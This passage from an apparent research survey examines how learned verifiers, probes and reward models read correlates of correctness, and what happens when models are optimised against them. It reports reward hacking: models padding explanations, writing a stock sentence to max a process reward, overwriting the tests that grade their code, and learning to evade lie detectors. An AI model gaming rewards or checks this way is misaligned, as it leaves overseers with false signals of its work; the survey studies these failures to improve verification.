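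The most direct test of whether probes measure coherence or correctness paired turns that fluently continued in the wrong direction with turns that took the right action despite the mistake. A probe that measured coherence would score the wrong turns higher, giving an AUROC below 0.5. All the hidden-state probes were at or below chance, while the attention probe was well above it. A probe given both hidden-state and attention features was near chance.

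The paper describes this test in two ways, and the difference affects what the test shows. In the main text, both the right and wrong turns follow a context that contains a mistake. In the appendix, only the right turn does, and the wrong turn follows a clean context. Under the appendix's design, a hidden-state probe could fail because it detects the earlier mistake and scores the next turn lower, which would be a different fault from measuring coherence. The probes of Goel and colleagues show that hidden states can contain a signal of an earlier mistake.

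The hidden states may still contain information about correctness. The probes learned from clean runs, where coherence and correctness mostly agreed, so training did little to make them distinguish the two. A hidden-state probe trained on some altered runs might do better.

Kim and colleagues' remedy does include such runs in its training. A first probe scores the hidden state, and a second uses that score and attention features from every layer to predict whether the turn is correct. On ToolBench the combination reached an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.765 for a probe on the last token's hidden state and 0.777 for one on the attention features alone. It also worked on unfamiliar mistakes: leaving one of the four kinds of mistake out of the second probe's training lowered the AUROC on that kind by at most 0.025.

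### Correcting for a named correlate

If a developer knows which correlate a reward model uses, one option is to remove it from the hidden state. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged the final hidden states for wordy right answers and for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a vector $p$ of length 1. Before the model computes its score, they replace each hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

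which has no component along $p$. The AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy right answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. The old DeBERTa model's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it had little besides length to go on.

The method also worked for hedging but not for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage.

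A second option is to change the training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual rewrites to decide how much each preference pair should count. The rewrites come from fixed rules that strip surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the chosen response while preserving its content. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the margin $m$, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.
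2. Put a rewrite in place of the chosen response and compute the new margin $m'$.
3. Set the sensitivity $s$ to $|m - m'|$, plus a penalty if $m'$ is negative, and average over the rewrites.
4. Multiply the pair's loss by $\max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$.

If plain formatting lowers a pair's margin from 1.5 to 0.9, the pair counts for 0.4 of its usual weight, and if the margin falls to −0.1, it counts for 0.1. The rewrites are never used as training examples. The weights change during training because a pair matters only if the current model relies on its surface features. Fixing the weights before training gave worse results than ordinary training.

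Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes the benchmark's hard comparisons as those where the better response has the plainer style. On these, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. The gains are substantial, but guessing would give 50%. Style had led the smaller model to choose the worse response more often than not, and with the method it still did no better than chance. The larger model ended only slightly above chance.

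Both methods require someone to name the correlate first, either to build the contrast or to write the rules, and so do most others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts from five correlates: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. A benchmark used in *BiasReducer* has seven categories, including authority, sentiment and assertiveness. Neither list includes the preference for a particular language model's style that Fein and colleagues found. Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty made a language model's answers shorter but more overconfident.

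### Causal methods without a list

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the correlate. Their method, CausalRM, splits the hidden state into two vectors, one for whatever causes people's preferences and one for everything else:

- The reward comes from the causal vector alone, with the usual pairwise loss.
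- A penalty limits how much information the causal vector can hold.
- A second scorer tries to predict the annotators' choices from the other vector. Training reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the part of the network that makes the split, which therefore learns to make this scorer fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from both vectors, so the network can't simply throw information away.

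Compared with an ordinary reward model, accuracy on preference pairs from unfamiliar datasets rose from 83.0% to 85.6% in mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% in dialogue. It fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, one of the two familiar mathematics datasets.

Yang and colleagues also planted a correlate in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue, and CausalRM lost 1.7. An earlier method that only limits the information in the hidden state lost 4.0, so limiting that information may account for most of the protection.

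The rest of the method has no way to identify which features cause a preference. If annotators tend to choose longer responses, length predicts their choices. The pairwise loss then rewards the network for keeping length in the causal vector, and the second scorer pushes it out of the other vector. Only the information limit works against this, and it favours whatever predicts choices most efficiently, which could be length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause a preference and which merely accompany it. Separating them requires an additional assumption.

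Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that a good response reflects what the prompt asked for. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone, using several responses to each prompt. The prompt's intent is most of what the responses share, and quirks of style tend to average out. A large reconstruction error suggests that a response has drifted from the prompt. They add this error as an extra term in the pairwise loss when training the reward model, which raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%.

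Style rarely misleads the decoder. When it compared a preferred response with a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the style, it ranked the original higher 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so it measures relevance rather than quality and would pass a wrong answer that was on topic. Relevance can also favour the worse response. A refusal to help with a harmful request looks off-topic next to an answer that complies, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

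## What happens when a model is optimised against the verifier

If a reward model gives higher scores to long or confident answers, the harm is limited while it only scores finished text. The harm grows once those scores determine which answers a system keeps or a model learns to write.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The phrase "let me check" appears in 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and a verifier has learned to pass exactly those answers that contain it. The verifier judges 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, and keeping only the 580 it passes raises accuracy from 60% to 93%. But if its score becomes a training reward, the model can get the maximum reward by writing the phrase every time. All the answers then pass, and accuracy among them is back at 60%, or lower if the model has stopped doing useful work that the reward didn't depend on.

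### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguished four ways in which selecting on a proxy can fail:

- **Regressional:** the score is the target plus some error, so the highest scores are partly due to error. The best-scoring of 64 answers is usually good, but not as good as its score suggests.
- **Extremal:** the score tracked the target over the range of the training data and stops doing so outside it. Among answers of 100 to 300 words, the longer ones may be more complete, but that implies nothing about answers of 3,000 words.
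- **Causal:** the correlate accompanies the target without producing it. Adding "let me check" to a wrong answer doesn't correct it.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim learns what the score rewards and supplies it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cite an attack that made language-model graders approve a response consisting only of a colon.

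Training against a verifier can involve several of these at once. Gradient descent reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find a verifier's errors much as an attacker would, even though it has no aim.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let $V$ be an answer's true quality and $X$ the verifier's error, so that the score is $U = V + X$. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. The expected value of $V$ given $U$ is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of $V$ and $U$ divided by the variance of $U$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, that covariance is just the variance of $V$, so

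$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V) + \operatorname{var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, the expected quality is half the score. If both variances are 1 and a system picks the top-scoring of 16 answers, the winning score averages about 2.5 and the winner's quality about 1.25. A perfect verifier would pick answers with an average quality of 1.77. Selection still helps a great deal despite the inflated score, and choosing from more answers helps further. The top-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average quality of about 2.3.

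This last result depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The next table keeps $V$ normal and the error variance at 1, and changes only the shape of the error distribution. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially, while Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, which shrink only as a power of the error.

| Score $u$ | Expected quality, normal error | Laplace error | Student's $t$ error |
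|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 almost always comes from an ordinary answer and an enormous error. An error of 20 is hardly less likely than one of 18, so the high score is little evidence that the answer is better than average. Past a certain point, stricter selection brings the expected quality back towards the average. A verifier could have heavy-tailed error if a few strange inputs, such as strings of meaningless tokens, get extreme scores. Squeezing the score into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help with selection, because the ranking stays the same.

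Expected quality does not fall below average under any of these distributions. Optimisation can make answers worse than they were at the start only if high scores go with low quality, for example because padding has replaced reasoning.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tracked how the quality of a language model's answers changes as optimisation proceeds. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against one of the small models, and recorded the scores the large reward model gave to the language model's answers. Those scores rose, levelled off and then fell, while the small model's scores kept rising.

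They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers that the optimised model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ answers, and the second is for reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the initial gain and the later loss, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

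Picking the best of $n$ answers produces a KL divergence from the original model of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The square root of this divergence, $d$, is about 1.35 for 16 answers and 2.43 for 1,000, so selection is a fairly weak form of optimisation. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further.

Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, but this can fail when the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model writes some odd string once in a million answers and the verifier gives it a score of 1,000. A model that writes the string in 1% of its answers raises its average score by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, compared with 1.8 for picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers.

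According to Tiwari and colleagues, Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it. Later researchers reduced the decline by combining several reward models. The curves have a weakness, though, because the judge that revealed the decline was itself a learned model and may share errors with the small models trained on its verdicts. More recent experiments avoid this problem by using tasks where a program can compute the true reward.

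### One probe as selector and as reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, June 2026), a Stanford course project, used one probe both to select answers and to train the model. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is very small by current standards. Its task was Countdown, which requires combining three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once.

The model was first trained with a program that checks the equations. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning then predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer would be right. The AUROC still averaged 0.93 when calculated separately for each problem, so the result wasn't mainly due to some problems being harder than others.

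The probe worked well as a selector. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% for a single attempt to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. When the system answered only the half of cases in which the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were right. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 8.6 points from choosing among 16 attempts. Yeung and Ramaswamy give no figure for a plain majority vote, which might achieve some of these gains without a probe.

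They then trained the small model for another 100 updates with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy during training fell from 57% to 32%. On held-out problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. Accuracy held up fairly well for the first 30 updates, so a developer who checked at that point would have seen little wrong. A second run started from an earlier version of the model, which had not yet been trained against the program. That model deteriorated almost immediately, and its held-out accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

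To look for an explanation in the model's style, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven stock features each answer contained, such as "step by step", numbered steps or words like "verified". Before the probe became the reward, 15% of answers had three or more of these features, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one of these answers, the model had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68 and offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

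This looks like a causal failure, but the probe must have been reading more than the stock features, because a correlation of 0.32 is far too weak to produce an AUROC of 0.98. The model in the first run also learned to write many answers per attempt and the model in the second only one, yet both scored 0.99. Nobody tested whether adding the stock phrases to otherwise unchanged attempts raised the score, so their role remains a plausible guess.

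The model could also have raised its score without changing its text. The probe read hidden states from a reference copy of the model, but the researchers replaced that copy with the latest version in each round of training. Any change in how the model represented its answers therefore affected the reward.

To test whether the model used the probe's direction, they added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. They compared its accuracy with that after adding a random direction of the same size. Before the probe served as a reward, the difference in accuracy at three strengths was −7, +2 and −3 points. Afterwards it was +4, +8 and −5 points. Adding a different direction, which also predicted correctness but had not been the reward, never gave an accuracy more than 2 points from that of a random one.

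They conclude that optimisation turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it. The evidence for this is thin. Each accuracy comes from about 100 problems, so the 8-point difference between the probe's direction and the random one could easily be chance. Most of that difference also comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 24% to 17%, while the probe's direction raised it by less than 2 points.

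### Keeping an exact checker in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried safer ways to use the probe in training. One was to multiply its score by the program's, which is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the proper form and 0 for no answer. A wrong answer then gets at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. The trained model did not collapse. Its accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the program's reward alone, but the difference was not significant when they counted one attempt per problem. A wrong answer could still get a higher reward than a right one, for example if the wrong answer had a probe score of 1 and the right answer had a probe score of 0.05.

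Another method kept the program's reward but trained only on the four attempts out of eight that the probe scored highest. Accuracy was again about the same, but the number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, so the probe still changed how the model wrote.

They also proposed, but did not test, using the probe's scores to set the baseline in reinforcement learning. Their form of reinforcement learning measures each attempt's reward relative to a baseline, normally the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The proposed baseline is the probe's average score for those other attempts. An attempt's own probe score wouldn't affect its baseline, so a high score would bring it no advantage.

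Other researchers use a similar safeguard. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that rewards good reasoning only when running the program shows it to be correct. The method in *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards attempts for having similar hidden states, but only among attempts that reached the right answer. All of these methods need an exact way to check answers, so they are hardest to use on open-ended tasks, where a learned verifier would be most useful.

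### Process reward models as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems from AIME 2024 with a process reward model's score as the only reward, and measured accuracy separately. With a Skywork reward model of 1.5 billion parameters, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

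That sentence receives the maximum reward because the reward was the lowest score of any step, and the sentence contains no mistake. A verifier that judged perfectly whether each step was valid could give it the same score. The main fault is therefore using the lowest step score as the whole reward, because this does not require a solution to make progress towards an answer.

For the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from style. They had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original model and 0.641 for the trained model, falling to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In their static tests, it had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, which suggests that the trained model had learned phrasing that the reward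 model scores especially highly. The other 57% could come from anything that survives rewording, such as the amount of algebra. It isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed.

Accuracy was near zero from the start because these problems are too hard for such a small model. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can rise without any improvement, but not how much skill a competent model would lose. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found such a loss, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a process reward model's score fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K.

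Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that inflate the scores of flawed solutions. The Qwen reward model resisted that search but still failed as a training reward.

### Measuring the divergence exactly

A program that checks only final answers can't show whether a model's reasons have improved. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can score the reasons too. An access rule allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model with about 4 billion parameters explains a decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of named features that matter, with recall, the share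 of one of these sets that the explanation covers.

The researchers trained the model against several faulty verifiers while the exact program scored every explanation in the background. Most of the faulty verifiers were hand-written rather than learned, which made it possible to give each one a single known defect. One of them checks only whether the named features are sufficient to settle the decision. Adding more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so an explanation that names everything always passes. If three features settle a decision and the model names those three and five others, this verifier gives it a perfect score. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so the true score is

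$$\frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

The table shows the first run with each verifier. The true score on held-out cases was 0.73 before training.

| Verifier used as the reward | Its own score at the end of training | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Checks only for sufficient features | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
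| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Works from an outdated rule | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Language model extracts the features | 1.00 | 0.87 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Noisy verifiers, which misread at random, did about as much damage, but their scores stayed low, so a developer would have known something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency verifier's score would have looked like success.

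Checking only the decision failed for another reason. The training method compares attempts at the same case and gives each one an advantage of roughly

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward. Nearly every explanation soon stated the right decision, so all the rewards were equal and the advantages were zero. The model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 updates. For the same reason, a model would learn nothing from a probe that read only a problem's difficulty.

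The outdated rule and the language-model judge did no visible harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even though their score levels were wrong. The researchers also measured how often each verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher. Before training, the rate on their test texts was 50% for the decision-only check and 21% for the sufficiency check. The judge's rate was 9%, but they measured it only after these runs, on texts from the training cases. These rates, together with whether each verifier tends to score too high or too low, fit the outcomes of the runs, although the researchers established part of this fit in hindsight. The result for the judge comes from a single run.

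Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, another model and different training settings. In all ten repeat runs, the true score was lower with the sufficiency verifier than with the exact reward, and in seven of them the drop was more than twice its standard error. But the drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, far below the original 0.22, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference.

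Gupta and Joshi reach a compatible conclusion from a much wider range of studies, that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a verifier rewards a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

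Random errors therefore weaken the training signal but don't reverse it as long as $J$ is positive. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 problem set, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

An error that depends on the text can be far worse. A model trained with an arithmetic checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Training can reinforce such a trigger only if the model sometimes writes it, and the model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. A verifier's AUROC on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use as a reward, because a trigger that appears in one ordinary answer in a thousand hardly affects the AUROC but may appear in every answer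 after training.

### Probe rewards that worked

The main success is the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, described at the start. Their reward probes scored a model's attempts to retract or correct its own false claims. After training, the model made fewer false claims, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, but about as many checkable claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before), so the drop didn't come from vaguer answers. The probes also remained just as useful for choosing corrections when they were run on the trained model's hidden states. Using Gemini as the reward would have cost about 90 times as much.

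Prasad and colleagues' method differed from the failed one in at least three ways. First, the probes read the hidden states of a fixed copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. They say this is why the model changed its behaviour instead of learning to evade the probes. Second, the reward multiplied the probe's score by a language model's judgments of whether the text was legible and on topic, so an empty answer like the one in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment would earn little. Third, the probes were trained on both successful and failed corrections, which the reward was meant to distinguish.

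No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. A fixed copy can't be enough by itself, because the reward models in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment were fixed too. The evaluation also has a weakness, which is that Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final verdicts. If the probes had learned some of Gemini's mistakes, exploiting those mistakes would have counted as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

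In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the model was then trained on these pairs. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe could still detect toxicity afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe scored all the responses before training began, so it never scored new text that the model produced during training. The result comes from one run and 100 test prompts. Using an ordinary text classifier in place of the probe lowered the share of toxic responses further, to 11%.

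Preference training with a lie detector can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that honesty was more likely with an accurate detector, a strong KL penalty and little exploration during training.

A direction in the hidden state can also be used to penalise cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model could overwrite the tests that graded its code, and did so in 99.9% of attempts. The researchers found a direction associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on it. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The model still cheated about twice as often as it solved a problem.

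Internal features can also fail without any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested features of a robot's control model that were associated with success in a small pilot. Using these features to choose among candidate actions gave a much higher internal reward than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often.

A verifier that seems to survive optimisation may have had little influence on it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. Their verifier tests a claim by reversing the choice that the claim defends. For example, if the agent says that a feature is important, the verifier removes the feature and measures how much accuracy drops. The agent's search maximised accuracy plus a weighted verifier score. Lee and colleagues divided the average size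 of the verifier's contribution by the standard deviation of accuracy, and in their earlier set-up the result was between 0.007 and 0.089. The verifier hardly affected the search in that set-up, so the fact that the agent did not exploit it was no evidence that it was robust.

When the agent could query the verifier before committing to an explanation, it kept the claims that passed. Its explanations did worse on held-out data, although part of the decline may be due to how the score treats small systems. Prasad and colleagues' probes faced a more serious test because training did change their model's behaviour, but the researchers accept that further optimisation might still teach a model to evade the probes.

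## Tests that reveal what a verifier reads

Training a model against a verifier can reveal that the verifier reads a correlate of correctness, but other tests take fewer resources. Each of these tests checks only one or two alternative explanations for a high score, so a verifier can pass several of them without detecting correctness.

| Test | Procedure | Rival explanation | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
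|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | Predict the labels from the problem alone | The verifier reads difficulty or topic | It adds something to the baseline's features | Features the baseline lacks; correlates in the attempt |
| Text-only or length baseline | Predict the labels from the attempt's words or length | The verifier reads surface wording | It beats a simple reader of the text | What a better reader would find |
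| Within-problem comparison | Compare right and wrong attempts at one problem | The verifier reads difficulty | Its score depends on the attempt | Haste, length, tone |
| Control task | Train the same probe on arbitrary labels | The probe memorises | Real labels are easier to learn than arbitrary ones | Every correlate in the hidden state |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels and retrain | Leaked data, a bug or luck | The score depends on the real labels | Every correlate of those labels |
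| Counterfactual pairs | Change the property and keep the correlate, or the reverse | The verifier reads that correlate | It responds to the property itself | Traces of the editing; other kinds of error |
| Transfer | Test on new errors or domains | The verifier reads a quirk of its training data | What it reads also works elsewhere | Correlates common to both settings |
| Regressing out correlates | Subtract what known correlates predict, then retrain | The verifier reads those correlates | Some signal remains without them | Non-linear traces and unnamed correlates |
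| Causal intervention | Change the hidden state along the probe's direction | The model does not use the direction | The model's output depends on it | Whether the direction tracks correctness |

### Baselines without hidden states

A question-only baseline matters most when each problem has only one attempt. As Bulut notes, the only way to look for information about the attempt in that case is to measure what a probe adds to the baseline.

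The baseline has to include any feature that makes the labels easy to predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a problem with test sets that mix easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model tends to get the earlier ones right and the later ones wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model often gets wrong, and to fit the probe only to questions from that period, so that the date no longer helps it predict the labels.

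A text-only baseline can also mislead if it has less information than the probe. Yuan and colleagues compared their probe on the first step of a solution, which had an AUROC of 0.79, with a classifier that used the word frequencies in that step and reached 0.59. They conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them. But word frequencies are a crude summary of a line of algebra. The hidden state at the end of the first step also carries information about the question, which the text classifier was not given, so some of the 0.20 difference may come from the question's difficulty.

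Their comparison of attempts at the same problem controls for problem difficulty, but it used few problems, and it used complete solutions instead of first steps. For the 3-billion-parameter model, on 18 problems with both right and wrong attempts, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the standardised difference of 0.55 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, which is well above chance but well below the 0.95 the probe reached across problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the same conversion gives only 0.54.

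Another way to control for length is to build a test set in which length doesn't help predict the answer. In 2026 Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for methods that analyse a model's written reasoning. In one, the method has to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative cases within every 500-token band of length, and the two counts differ by at most one for each prompt. Probes trained on other kinds of problem still reached AUROCs above 0.90 on this set. But across the main tasks, a classifier that used only word frequencies rivalled the probes.

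The model's confidence in its own output is a useful baseline too. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, probed seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. For the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the average probability of the answer's tokens detected errors better than the probe did. The largest lead was 0.101 according to the results table, although the text gives 0.157. This baseline can't reveal which correlate a probe reads, but it can show that the probe isn't worth the trouble. (A probe does have the advantage of being available before the model answers.)

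### Control tasks

A probe might also do well because it is flexible enough to memorise its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary one random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

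| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Limiting that layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

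*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best model for that task is one that only memorises.

A bigger limitation for learned verifiers is that a linear probe that detected only difficulty would pass. High selectivity indicates that a probe relies on information that is easy to read from the hidden state, and difficulty is easy to read.

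Researchers can adapt the control to a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could succeed by reading position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left position as predictive of the labels as before. All 50 main probes outscored this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must have read something besides position.

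### Why shuffled labels prove little

A more common control shuffles the labels across the whole training set. If performance drops to chance, researchers often conclude that the probe had learned the intended property. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a shuffled label $Y'$ has no connection with anything in the hidden state:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y' \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[Y']$$

The best a probe can do is output the same number for every input, whether it had been reading correctness, difficulty or answer length.

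Suppose a model answers 500 questions about famous people and 500 about obscure ones, and gets 90% of the first group right and 10% of the second. A probe that reads only fame has an AUROC of 0.90. Shuffling the correctness labels across all 1,000 questions makes about half the labels in each group positive, so fame no longer predicts them. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels scores about 0.50, whether the original probe read only fame or read the truth perfectly.

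*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests probes that judge answers to medical questions. With shuffled labels, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.488, which the paper says confirms that the signal is "correctness-driven". But a probe that had learned how exam writers phrase wrong answers would have given the same result. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) similarly cites a fall to 33.2% accuracy on a three-way task as evidence that its probe depends on "meaningful" labels.

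Shuffling the labels catches some faults, such as test data leaking into training or a probe with so much freedom that random labels give equally good results. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of models' answers in conversation, between 29% and 59% of the shuffles matched the real probe's result on some models, so the real probe's results on those models are no evidence that it learned anything from its labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a protocol for tests on brain recordings, accurately describes the control as a test of whether performance depends on the labels, not of "freedom from other confounding".

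Shuffling labels within groups is much more informative. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) covers classifiers that use people's eye movements, in one case to predict correctness from how people read computer programs. When the researchers shuffled labels only among readings of the same program, one measure of eye movements still had an average AUROC of 0.71. The shuffle removed any link between a particular reading and its label, so the 0.71 came from recognising the program. A developer could shuffle labels among attempts at the same problem to find out how much of a probe's score comes from problem difficulty.

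*Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen a test set in training, recommends using both a random-label task to test for memorising and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences to test for correlates.

### Counterfactual pairs and transfer

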